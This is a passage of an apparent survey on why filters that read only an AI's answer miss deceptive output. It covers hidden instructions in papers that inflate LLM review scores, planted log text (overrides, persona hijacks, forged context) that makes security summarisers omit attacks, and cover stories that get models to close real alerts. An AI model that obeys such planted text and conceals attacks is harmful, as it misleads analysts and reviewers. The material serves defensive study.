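That conclusion is broader than the evidence. GPT-4o already gave these rejected papers scores of about 8, which left little room for an increase, and other models respond differently to similar wording. When Zhu and colleagues tested a nearly identical instruction, GPT-5 mini's ratings rose by 0.35. The test does show that we can infer little about a planted instruction's effect from its presence. Obedience rates were also low for the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web.

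Collu and colleagues wrote stronger prompts that imitated the formatting a chat system uses internally to separate messages. These raised GPT-4o's scores significantly more than any of the earlier prompts they tested. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, though success depended heavily on using the right formatting for each model. The prompts still worked after letters were replaced with look-alikes or keywords were split up, changes that made them harder to find with a text search.

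### Results for 2026 systems

Two benchmarks from 2026 show large differences between models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. They used the altered font again, with one instruction at the start of each paper, and looked only at papers that the model had scored below 8 without the instruction. The table shows the range of results across the three conferences for four of the models.

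| Model | Score rose | Score reached at least 8 | Fewer negative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3–74.3% | 62.6–69.4% | 31.2–49.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.8–96.4% | 25.8–94.1% | 21.1–35.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8–13.3% | 0.0–7.6% | 37.5–41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3–13.0% | 0.3–4.9% | 29.5–34.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept their scores, while Gemini 3 Flash raised about three in four of its scores. The Gemini figures for ICLR 2025 come from few papers, though, because the model had already scored about 87% of that sample at 8 or higher.

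The last column shows that criticism decreased in about a third of GPT-5.4's reviews. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that hidden text softens criticism even when the score doesn't change, but any change to the input can also alter the number of negative cues in a review. If that number rose, fell and stayed the same equally often, it would fall in a third of reviews even without an attack. The table doesn't report how often it rose.

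The GPT-4o mini results are more informative because failed attacks can't explain much on the ICLR 2023 papers, where the hidden instruction raised the score in 91.9% of cases. But the number of negative cues fell in only 21.1%, so most of the manipulated reviews had a higher score and at least as many negative cues.

This combination lets a filter check one thing, whether the score fits the text. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how well this might work. GPT-4.1 read human reviews without their scores and predicted the scores. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.78 with the true scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is accurate enough to notice a glowing score on a damning review, but not a 6 that was changed to an 8.

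Teo and colleagues planted text after the conclusions of 50 rejected papers and ran the papers through four automated review systems, including one of their own. With the planted text, the score that GPT-4.1 inferred from one system's reviews rose from 6.88 to 9.30. The reviews themselves had become more favourable, which a classifier could have detected.

Teo and colleagues report that the planted text strongly influenced all four systems in at least some cases. Their own system's average score changed the least, from 6.44 to 6.70, but its results varied widely. In 8 of the 50 cases it detected the planted text, and in most of these it treated the text as a serious ethical violation. The researchers attribute this partly to the design, which makes the model study the paper before writing a review, and partly to the input. Claude, the underlying model, received each page both as text and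 as an image, and the planted text was missing from the image. A filter that checks only the finished review would not have access to this mismatch.

Neither benchmark establishes how the newest models would perform. Teo and colleagues tested systems built on older models such as Claude Sonnet 4. Li and colleagues included models released up to May 2026 but tested them all with the same blunt instruction. When they varied the wording for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest wording controlled the outcome almost completely and the weaker ones had much smaller effects, so an attacker who tried several wordings on GPT-5.4 might do better than the table suggests.

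### How conferences treat hidden instructions

Conferences have a remedy that doesn't depend on reading the review, because they know who submitted the paper. Keuper notes that ICLR's 2026 rules explicitly forbid manipulative prompt injections, and Li and colleagues report that the conference classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

The rules also apply to reviewers. ICLR later summarised them as a duty to disclose any use of a language model and to take responsibility for its output. A reviewer who submits a review tilted by hidden text would therefore be responsible for it, even though the author caused the tilt. This gives reviewers a reason to read the paper, which is the only check that can reveal a missing criticism.

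It isn't clear how often the ban has led to a rejection. For its 2026 process, ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions and 779 rejected without review, but the 779 include all procedural and content violations.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also forbids any attempt at prompt injection, according to its *Peer-review Ethics*. Yet its organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models. The papers they sent out contained hidden instructions that made a language model include telltale phrases in its review (Library Learning Space, 2026). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers linked to them had violated the rules.

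Matching phrases worked for ICML because the organisers had chosen the phrases and knew exactly what to search for. In the camera test, the attacker chose the words, which were ordinary praise. The operator of a shopping assistant also has less power over whoever wrote the page. It can remove the page from its index, as OpenAI reportedly did with the fake stores, but only after someone has noticed the deception.

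## Security-log summaries that leave out the attack

Large organisations record far more computer activity than their staff can read. Web servers, login services and laptops log almost everything they do, and analysts in a security operations centre search the logs for signs of an attack. Several vendors now offer language models that summarise these logs. If a summary leaves out a break-in, the analyst may do nothing, which gives the intruder more time.

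Intruders can easily get text into these logs. A web server usually records the requested address and the user agent, a line that identifies the browser. A login service records the username someone typed, even when the login fails. The sender chooses all of this text, so a single request can carry both the attack and an instruction to overlook it, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

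LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrates the method on three kinds of log, each with a different unnamed model. Every summary gave a false source address and didn't mention the change. In the third case, a failed Windows login, the summary also replaced the computer's name with that of a payroll machine, which could send an analyst to investigate the wrong computer. Windows had kept all 240 characters that the researcher entered as a username and domain, more than enough for an instruction. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided that the issue didn't need an immediate fix. A network address is a structured artifact, but accurate log summaries are full of them, so a pattern filter has no basis for removing the false one.

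Text in a log can also make an AI summary leave out the attack. Conference slides by Nakajima (2026) cite a report by the security company Sygnia, which made AI summaries for analysts omit malicious logs by adding comments to a script. These demonstrations show that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it works.

### The experiment

Pandey and Bhujang measured success rates for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each task they generated 200 log entries from templates, using the field names and attack scenarios of two public security datasets. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to run database commands through a web address or to log in with stolen passwords, and 80 were harmless. The researchers planted text in one field of each malicious entry, always one that an outside attacker could control.

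They tested four types of planted text:

- A *direct override* orders the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
- A *persona hijack* claims that someone in authority, such as an administrator, has already cleared the entry.
- *Context manipulation* imitates the formatting around the log, so that the log seems to end and a forged verdict seems to follow.
- An *obfuscated payload* makes an override look like encoded text.

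They also tested four defences. The "naive" one passes the log fields to the model with no protection. The "structured" one puts each field in tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The "sanitized" one adds a keyword scrubber that replaces likely injection phrases before the model reads them. The "constrained" one uses the structured prompt without the scrubber and forces the output into a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of a few prewritten sentences.

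The model had to classify each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. With four attacks, four defences and three tasks, there were 48 conditions.

The study measures the attacker's success in two ways. The *suppression rate* is the share of malicious entries that the model labels benign. The *injection success rate* depends on the task. For classification, it equals the suppression rate. For recommendations, it is the share in which the model advises no action or discourages escalation. For summaries, it is the share in which the model accepts the planted instruction, omits the attack, or ends with a benign judgment that the log contradicts. The paper defines the suppression rate only for classification but also reports it for summaries, where it appears to count explicit "benign" labels.

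### Searching for the label

The table shows the results for summaries under the two attacks that worked best. Direct overrides succeeded in at most 15% of summaries under any defence, and obfuscated payloads never succeeded.

| Defence | Context manipulation: labelled benign | Context manipulation: attack succeeded | Persona hijack: labelled benign | Persona hijack: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
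| Naive | 0% | 96% | 7% | 49% |
| Structured | 0% | 75% | 3% | 44% |
| Sanitized | 0% | 27% | 20% | 35% |
| Constrained | 0% | 38% | 0% | 24% |

A security team might monitor the summaries by searching for explicit benign labels. Without defences, context manipulation succeeded in about 115 of 120 summaries, and none had such a label (a single one would have appeared in the results as 1%). Across all four defences, the attack succeeded in about 283 of 480 summaries, and the search would have found none of them. It would do somewhat better against persona hijacks, but without defences it would find at most 8 of about 59 successful ones.

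The paper's example of a successful attack is a summary that calls the entry "routine application traffic" and adds that it "has been classified as benign". A search for the word "benign" would have caught this summary, yet the suppression rate for this attack is zero under every defence. The rate must therefore count something narrower than the word, and the paper doesn't explain what. A word search might catch more than the table suggests, but like other phrase lists, it would raise false alarms and be easy to evade.

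The study also has no control condition in which the model summarises malicious entries without planted text, so in principle some of the 96% could be the model's own mistakes. The obfuscated payloads are a rough substitute for that control. They succeeded in none of the summaries, which suggests that the model rarely overlooked these attacks unless the planted text influenced it. However, a strange string in a log could itself make an entry look suspicious.

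### Why an omission leaves nothing to match

A summary that leaves out an attack falsely reassures its reader. Suppose a log records 300 failed logins to one account, then a successful one, then a large transfer to an unknown server. A manipulated summary might read, "Overnight activity consisted mainly of scheduled backups and staff sign-ins." The evidence of manipulation is the missing sentence about the account, which a filter can't detect by matching patterns in the summary's text.

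Reversing the rule to flag every summary that fails to mention an attack doesn't help much, because the filter would also flag the summary of every quiet night. The filter needs the log to identify quiet nights. Coverage checks, which look for facts missing from an answer, are based on this idea.

Attacks that add something to the output are much easier to detect. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested whether planted text could make a log summariser tell analysts to contact an attacker's email address. A program could score the responses with fixed rules, and a pattern filter could block the address the same way. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) studied AI agents that read cloud logs and can run commands to fix problems. The attacker wanted the agent to run a harmful command. Shah argues that checking commands before they run would stop most of these attacks because dangerous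 commands have recognisable patterns.

Shah also found that checks on the incoming logs missed nearly all the planted texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one of 32 and Google's Model Armor none, although both recognised the same texts outside the log format. If planted text gets past the input check and causes the summary to omit something, a pattern filter on the answer is unlikely to catch the omission.

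*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model checks its own response before it reaches the analyst. The response must be in a set format and name an approved action, and the check flags attempts to run commands or reports of actions that never happened. This can stop an attacker from making the system run arbitrary commands, but it is not designed to catch omitted attacks. Because "none" is an approved action, a response that recommends doing nothing about a real attack can meet all the requirements.

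### Why summaries give the attacker more room

Context manipulation succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries but only 17% of undefended classifications. The attack text was of the same type in both tasks, so the difference comes mainly from the task.

An attacker who wants to corrupt a classification has to change the model's decision about whether a log entry is malicious. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a summary involves many smaller decisions, such as which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express uncertainty. Planted text can influence any of these without the model stating that the entry is harmless.

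Another possible reason is that a summary is supposed to report what the log contains, so a model that repeats an apparent final verdict from the log is close to doing what the analyst asked. A classifier has to reach its own verdict, and the attack signature is still in the entry. The study didn't test this explanation.

The two tasks also had different standards for success, since a softened summary could count as a successful attack but downgrading a malicious entry to "suspicious" did not. This explains little of the gap, because such downgrades stayed below 8% in every classification condition. Even if they all counted, context manipulation would have succeeded in no more than about a quarter of undefended classifications.

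Summaries were, however, less vulnerable than classifications to persona hijacks, which succeeded in 49% of undefended summaries and 68% of undefended classifications. A claim that an administrator has cleared the entry is a direct argument for one label, which may be why it works better when the model only has to produce a label. Averaged over the four attacks, the success rate without defences was 38% for summaries and 21% for each of the other two tasks.

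### Fixed output formats

With constrained output, the software accepts only prewritten sentences, so the model can't add an attacker's link, phone number or invented deadline to a summary. This reduced the success rate of context manipulation against summaries from 96% to 38%, or about 46 of 120 malicious entries.

The remaining attacks succeeded because the format limits what the model can write, but not what it concludes from the log. Some of the permitted summaries must lean towards benign because most log entries are harmless. Pandey and Bhujang explain that planted text can change how the model interprets the entry before it picks a template. The model then picks an approved template that is wrong for this log.

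Adding a fixed output format to a prompt can make attacks more successful. Persona hijacks succeeded in 15% of classifications with the structured prompt alone and in 33% with constrained output. For summaries under context manipulation, attacks succeeded 27% of the time with the keyword scrubber and 38% with the fixed format, though each figure could be off by seven to nine percentage points. Constrained output still had the lowest average success rate over all tasks and attacks, at 11.8% compared with 26.6% for the naive setup. The researchers didn't test it together with the scrubber, which seems the obvious next step because the scrubber works on the input and constrained output works on the output.

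A fixed format also lets other software recognise a benign template exactly, so a deployer can attach a rule to the model's decision. A rule that flagged every benign template would be pointless, because it would also flag nearly all harmless entries.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had language models read security alerts in a simulated company network and close those they judged benign. One model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed 31 of 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. As a result, 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier software had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue. Canale tested a rule that let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the earlier software had given a risk score below 0.9. The rule recovered 6 of the 17 attacks and added 4.6 false alarms a day. The risk score came from the logs, so a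 filter on the model's answer wouldn't have it.

### Limits of the study and later tests

Pandey and Bhujang tested one fairly old model on artificial logs. They don't describe how they scored free-text summaries, which matters because a scorer has to decide when a description is too soft. Their attacker also couldn't see the model's answers and try again. Their results show that generalising about models is risky. Their simulated analyst, which they had calibrated to earlier studies, predicted that direct overrides would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but the real model never followed one.

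The model also processed each log entry separately, while a real summary may cover hundreds, so the 96% figure is probably too high for many uses. In Emerging Evaluations Project's tests of five small open models, one planted entry among ten succeeded in 60.4% of runs. Among 50 entries it never succeeded, even though the planted text reached the model every time. But that attacker wanted the model to add an email address. Getting a model to leave out one entry may well be easier in a long log, where even an accurate summary omits most entries.

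Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a reply. The nearest published results differ in task or in what they count as success:

- Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three production models and report an average success rate of 83.4% without defences. Concealing an intruder's activity was one of four goals, so this isn't a rate for omissions. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together left 8.4% of attacks successful. Splitting the planted text across several log entries, which evades filters that examine one entry at a time, succeeded in 76.4% of cases.
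- Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, describes tests on a real company's security pipeline and lists suppressed detections among the possible effects. The abstract gives no success rates.

Canale's study of alerts is the most useful for judging newer models, and it supports Pandey and Bhujang's finding that claims of authority work better than orders. Fixed strings telling the model to classify an alert as benign almost never worked. Canale then let an automated attacker rewrite its text after seeing each verdict. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any planted text, and the attacker got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was harder to mislead. It closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text and 17% of the others after one attempt, and three more attempts produced no further successes.

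The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a suspicious tool for an urgent repair. They gave the models a plausible reason to dismiss the evidence and contained no instruction for an input filter to find. Canale also found that no answer cited an event missing from the material the models had received, so a check for invented events would have passed every wrongly closed alert.

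## What can be proved about a filter that sees only the answer

The experiments so far show that particular filters miss deceptive answers, but someone could still build a better filter. Two mathematical arguments show that there are limits to how good it could be. The first concerns computation. For some rules on what an assistant may write, no program can apply the rule without mistakes. The second concerns information. An honest answer and a deceptive answer can be the same sentence, so a filter that reads only the answer has to treat them alike. The information argument matters more in practice because it applies to answers as simple as the total of an invoice, and it suggests giving the filter more to read.

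### When an exact filter exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when a filter can be perfect. An answer is a *string*, meaning a finite sequence of characters, and a policy is a set of forbidden strings. A filter is a program that receives the user's prompt and the model's answer and always finishes with a verdict, block or pass. It is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything.

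Whether an exact filter exists depends on whether the policy is *decidable*, which means that some program can take any string and determine in finite time whether it is forbidden. Their Theorem 1 assumes a model that can emit every possible string, and has two parts:

- An exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.
- If the policy is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. A filter that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted string also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

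Half of the first part is immediate, since a program that decides the policy can serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose we have an exact filter and want to know whether a string w is forbidden. The filter needs a prompt as well as an answer, so a program runs the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces w. The search always ends because the model can emit every string. The program then runs the filter on w and the prompt it found, and the result shows whether w is forbidden, so the search and the filter together decide the policy.

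The second part follows by contradiction. If a filter erred on only finitely many strings, a programmer could add a list of those strings to it and reverse its verdict on each. The corrected filter would be exact, so the policy would be decidable after all.

The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so a filter that is itself a language model faces the same limit. Random choices don't remove the limit either, since Amer and colleagues show that if the policy is undecidable, every randomised filter that always finishes is wrong at least half the time on some answer.

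### Banned phrases and false arithmetic

A policy that forbids listed phrases is decidable, because a program can read the string once and check for each phrase. So is a policy defined by any regular expression, including one that takes some context into account, such as forbidding one word unless another comes right after it. Pattern filters can therefore enforce their own rules perfectly, but the rules describe the wrong set of answers, as Copilot's link redaction did in the EchoLeak attack.

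Truth is much harder to enforce. Amer and colleagues consider statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication, comparison, and phrases such as "for every number". One example is "Every even number above two is the sum of two primes." They prove that a policy that forbids exactly the false statements of this kind is undecidable. The proof relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program can list all the true statements without also listing false ones. If a program could decide which statements are false, another program could produce such a list by checking every statement in turn and printing the true ones.

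Some policies about falsehood remain decidable. If the statements use addition but not multiplication, a program can decide which are true. Checking whether the items on an invoice add up to its total is even easier.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about answers that contain programs. They considered rules that judge a program by what it does, such as a ban on malware. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore reliably enforce such a rule on every program. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that this already gives half of the first part of their theorem for one class of policies. Their main contribution is to state the condition in general and apply it to truth as well as programs.

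### What the theorem leaves open

Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply to real assistants, whose answers have a maximum length. There are only finitely many strings up to any given length, so a filter could in principle check each answer against a list of forbidden ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own use of Rice's theorem.

A list of every forbidden answer is impractical. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters, and someone would still have to know which ones to forbid. A good filter may need far less computation than such a list, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some cases no efficient filter exists. Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs models and a standard of harm for which no efficient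 filter can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it also reads the prompt. Because the standard of harm is constructed too, the result doesn't show that ordinary deceptive answers are this hard to detect.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, because it counts strings regardless of how often they occur. Some finite collection of answers makes up more than 99.9% of what an assistant writes. A filter that passes the permitted answers in this collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden answer through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of answers. Amer and colleagues note that such a filter exists for every policy, though no general method can construct it when the policy is undecidable.

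A low average error rate offers little protection against attackers, because they pick the answers that get through. If a fraction α of uses involve an attacker, who succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. For example, one attack in 10,000 uses, a success rate of 50% and a loss of $2,000 per success would cost ten cents per use on average, however well the filter handled everything else. This bound also holds for decidable policies, so it isn't a consequence of the theorem.

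One of the paper's corollaries concerns messages that lead their recipient to do harm, but the recipient is an idealised machine that runs any program it receives exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that this is "not a theorem about persuasion". The corollary doesn't establish whether a filter could recognise a fake security alert.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that some harmful prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails, even if prompts have a limited length. However, the unverifiable statement in his proof is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt. A filter can block a prompt without knowing that length, so the claim about guardrails doesn't follow from the proof.

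The decidability result is therefore mainly a reason not to promise a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues advise stating a tolerated error rate instead. The result doesn't explain why a filter would miss a particular false sentence in an email summary.

### Two invoices with the same answer

In Theorem 1, each string is either forbidden or permitted, whatever the prompt. Deceptive answers don't form a fixed set like this, because the same words can be deceptive in one conversation and honest in another.

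In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to summarise a $500 invoice, but an instruction planted in the invoice makes the assistant report a total of $50. The paper calls this *content-only manipulation*, because the assistant still performs the requested task and only the content changes. A check on which actions the assistant takes would find nothing unusual.

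Now suppose another user asks about an invoice that really is for $50. Both users read "The total is $50." A deterministic filter that reads only this sentence must either block it both times, suppressing a correct answer, or pass it both times, letting a false one through. A filter that decides at random does no better on average. If it blocks the sentence with probability b, it errs on the honest answer with probability b and on the deceptive one with probability 1 − b, so it makes an average of one error across the two answers.

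Unlike the decidability theorem, this argument applies to very short answers and doesn't need an idealised reader. It also doesn't depend on a hard computation, since comparing 50 with 500 is easy. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the filter still wouldn't have the invoice.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether attacks like this work on a recent model. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, none of which succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They had a model rewrite each attack so that it stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed only the content of an answer or action. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The test doesn't isolate the effect of content-only manipulation, because the rewriting changed several things at once.

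The argument covers only claims whose truth depends on a particular document or event, such as an invoice total or last night's sign-ins, which are the things people ask an assistant to summarise. A filter with general knowledge could still catch a summary that claims February has 31 days, since that is false whatever the source.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) describes a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. People wrote claims that one version of an article supports and the other contradicts. For example, the claim that Toyota's Prius family had sold fewer than five million cars is true according to an older version of one article and false according to a newer one. A classifier that sees only the claim gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. The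 researchers wanted to avoid a flaw in an earlier dataset, FEVER, in which the wording of the claims let a model do unexpectedly well without the evidence.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a similar flaw in tests for hallucinations, the false statements that models produce without any attacker. On HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote pairs of correct and false answers, a simple comparison of wording separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. On benchmarks where a model had answered freely, the same comparison had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. A filter that does well on wording alone may therefore have learned patterns that come from how the test was built.

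A second result by Glukhov and colleagues does hold for answers of limited length, but it also depends on something the filter can't see. Suppose a user asks a model to encode forbidden text with a code that only the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking answer could then be forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that treats a text and its encoded version alike has to permit everything or nothing. But this attack needs a reader who wants the hidden content and can decode it, whereas the victim of an indirect prompt injection reads the sentence and believes it, as in the invoice example.

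### The smallest possible error rate

The invoice example leads to a formula for the lowest error rate that any filter can reach if it sees only the answer. The derivation here is this reference's own, though it applies a standard result about classification. It uses three quantities:

- π is the share of all answers that are deceptive.
- P_d(a) is the probability that a deceptive answer has exactly the text a.
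- P_h(a) is the probability that an honest answer has exactly the text a.

Out of all answers, a share πP_d(a) are deceptive and have the text a, and a share (1 − π)P_h(a) are honest and have the same text. If the filter blocks this text, it is wrong about the honest share. If it passes the text, it is wrong about the deceptive share. The best filter accepts the smaller error. A filter that sometimes blocks the text and sometimes passes it gets a weighted average of the two errors, which is never below the smaller one. Adding up the smaller errors over every possible text gives:

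minimum error = Σₐ min(πP_d(a), (1 − π)P_h(a))

If half of all answers are deceptive, this equals ½(1 − TV). TV is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of |P_d(a) − P_h(a)| over all texts. It is 0 if every text is equally likely as a deceptive answer and as an honest one, and 1 if no text can occur as both. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses the ½(1 − TV) form to derive a limit on detecting AI-written text. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the same relation between minimums and total variation distance to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours an attacker has built into a model.

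The next table applies the formula to 1,000 invented answers, of which 200 are deceptive, so π is 0.2. The assistant writes only three different sentences. Every deceptive answer misreports the amount of a $500 invoice, and every honest answer gives the amount on the invoice.

| Answer | Deceptive | Honest | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The total is $50." | 160 | 240 | Pass | 160 |
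| "The total is $500." | 0 | 552 | Pass | 0 |
| "The total is $50 and you must pay today." | 40 | 8 | Block | 8 |
| All answers | 200 | 800 | | 168 |

For the first sentence, P_d is 160/200, or 0.8, and P_h is 240/800, or 0.3. The formula takes the smaller of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Over all three sentences, the minimum error is 16.8%. With no filter, the error would be 20%. The best possible filter catches 40 of the 200 deceptive answers and blocks 8 honest ones.

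An adaptive attacker can do better by dropping the third sentence and always making the assistant write "The total is $50." That sentence would then be deceptive 200 times and honest 240 times. The best verdict would still be to pass it, so the filter would catch nothing.

If attacks are rarer, the minimum error falls, but the filter becomes less useful. Suppose only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the wording stays as in the table. The best filter then passes everything, because the formula counts both kinds of error equally. It is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but it never catches an attack. A deployer may consider a missed deception much worse than a blocked honest answer. Even so, blocking "The total is $50." would be worthwhile only if a missed deception were more than about 375 times as bad.

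The formula is much harder to use for long answers. Two long summaries almost never match word for word, so nobody can estimate the probabilities by counting. A planted instruction might also leave traces in the wording that a classifier could learn to recognise. Honest and manipulated paper reviews have similar themes and vocabulary, which suggests that such traces can be faint, but we can't calculate the minimum error from that similarity.

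### Adding the source

A filter that also receives the invoice can judge pairs of a source s and an answer a. Its minimum error has the same form:

minimum error = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ min(πP_d(s, a), (1 − π)P_h(s, a))

In the invented example, all the deceptive answers that report $50 come from invoices for $500, and all the honest ones come from invoices for $50. No pair of invoice and answer is both deceptive and honest, so every minimum is zero, and a filter that compares the two amounts makes no errors. In general, adding the source never raises the minimum error, because the filter could ignore it.

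A filter that has the source may still use it badly. Schuster and colleagues trained a model on FEVER and tested it on pairs of nearly identical evidence passages, only one of which supported the claim. The model changed its verdict in only 56% of these cases. This rose to 86% when they added their own data to the training.

The source can also be false. Suppose a fraudster sends a company a $500 invoice for work that nobody did, and the assistant accurately reports the total. The filter would receive the same invoice and answer if the work had been done, so it has to give the same verdict in both cases. The second formula still applies, but the minimum is no longer zero, because the same invoice and answer can be either deceptive or honest.

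The company could also check invoices against its purchase orders, which would expose the fake one unless the fraudster could alter those too. Each new record helps only if the attacker can't change it. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about defences that restrict only untrusted sources, which an attacker can evade by poisoning a trusted one. On the open web, an attacker can plant false information without breaking into anything. The BBC reporter's invented ranking of hot-dog eaters was on an ordinary web page, and the AI answers that repeated it accurately reflected their source.

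Schuster and colleagues deliberately included false sources in their data. They gave annotators false claims and the sentences that refuted those claims, then asked the annotators to edit each sentence until it supported the claim. A model trained on this data learns to accept the false claim when it receives the edited sentence. That is the right behaviour for a fidelity check, which can't establish whether the source is true.

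## Classifiers that judge meaning without checking the sources

A learned classifier is the simplest improvement on a pattern filter because it needs only the text. It can't separate identical answers like those in the invoice example, but many attacks are worded differently from honest text, and a classifier can use those differences even when the text contains no structured artifact or listed phrase.

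### How a classifier reaches a verdict

One common design is a small model trained on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. It estimates the probability that a new text is an attack, and the software blocks the text if that probability passes a threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, works this way. Developers can instead use a general-purpose language model, called a judge, which needs no special training and receives the text with a question, such as whether the text is a scam.

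A deployer can use either design to screen the emails and web pages an assistant reads or the answers it writes. Most published tests cover the first use, where the classifier looks for signs that a text is meant to steer an AI system. A classifier that screens answers must instead recognise sentences that would mislead a person. The closest evidence for that task comes from research on phishing emails and scam messages.

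### Reworded scams

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, cite tests in which traditional detectors, including Gmail's spam filter, became much less accurate after a language model rephrased the phishing emails. For their own test, they had a language model write six new versions of each of 3,300 real emails, with different organisations and lengths but the same purpose. Two language models then sorted all 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and legitimate, using only the subject and body.

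Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook only 33 phishing emails for legitimate ones, and it was slightly more accurate on the rewritten emails than on the originals. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, mistook 1,190, and rewriting the emails made it less accurate. A judge as good as Gemini might well flag the invented warning that a mailbox "closes at five today", which contained none of the words listed in the language rule tested earlier.

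Gemini also flagged 398 legitimate emails as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen. When the models also received the sender, links and attachment names, Gemini's false alarms fell to 215. This suggests that more context helps, but the test made the context unusually informative because rewritten phishing emails could use only look-alike or invented domains, while rewritten legitimate emails could use real ones.

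Text-message scams show the limits of judging meaning alone. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5, on scam messages collected from Reddit. The models recognised scams well but often flagged harmless messages, and the one model trained specifically to detect fraud had the highest share of false alarms among its flags. All five most often missed "wrong number" scams, in which a stranger pretends to have texted the wrong person and waits for a reply. The paper explains that these messages cover many topics and depend on the victim's replies, so they don't follow a few repeated scripts. An inbox summary saying that the IT desk is waiting for an answer gives an attacker the same advantage, because the fraud happens in the next message.

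### Cues learned from training data

A classifier can score well on a test by learning features that happen to accompany attacks in its training data. To look for such features, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless questions into one prompt and gave it to language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Across all the tests, these defended models refused the second question in 13% to 90% of cases. In the most extreme case, a defended Llama 3 model refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while the same model without the defence refused the second only 4% of the time. They attribute this to the training prompts, where attacks tend to come late, so the models learned to treat a late position as a sign of an attack.

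Those models were assistants trained to refuse, not separate filters. To test how words affect separate classifiers, the researchers ran them on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed those words and ran the prompts again. The table shows how many harmless prompts each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with attack-related words | The same prompts without those words |
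|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the abstract, a single trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%. For the classifiers, that figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which contain different prompts. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and the largest effect there is 30 percentage points, for ProtectAI v2. Trigger words caused most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms on these prompts but almost none of Deepset's, since Deepset flagged nearly everything with or without them.

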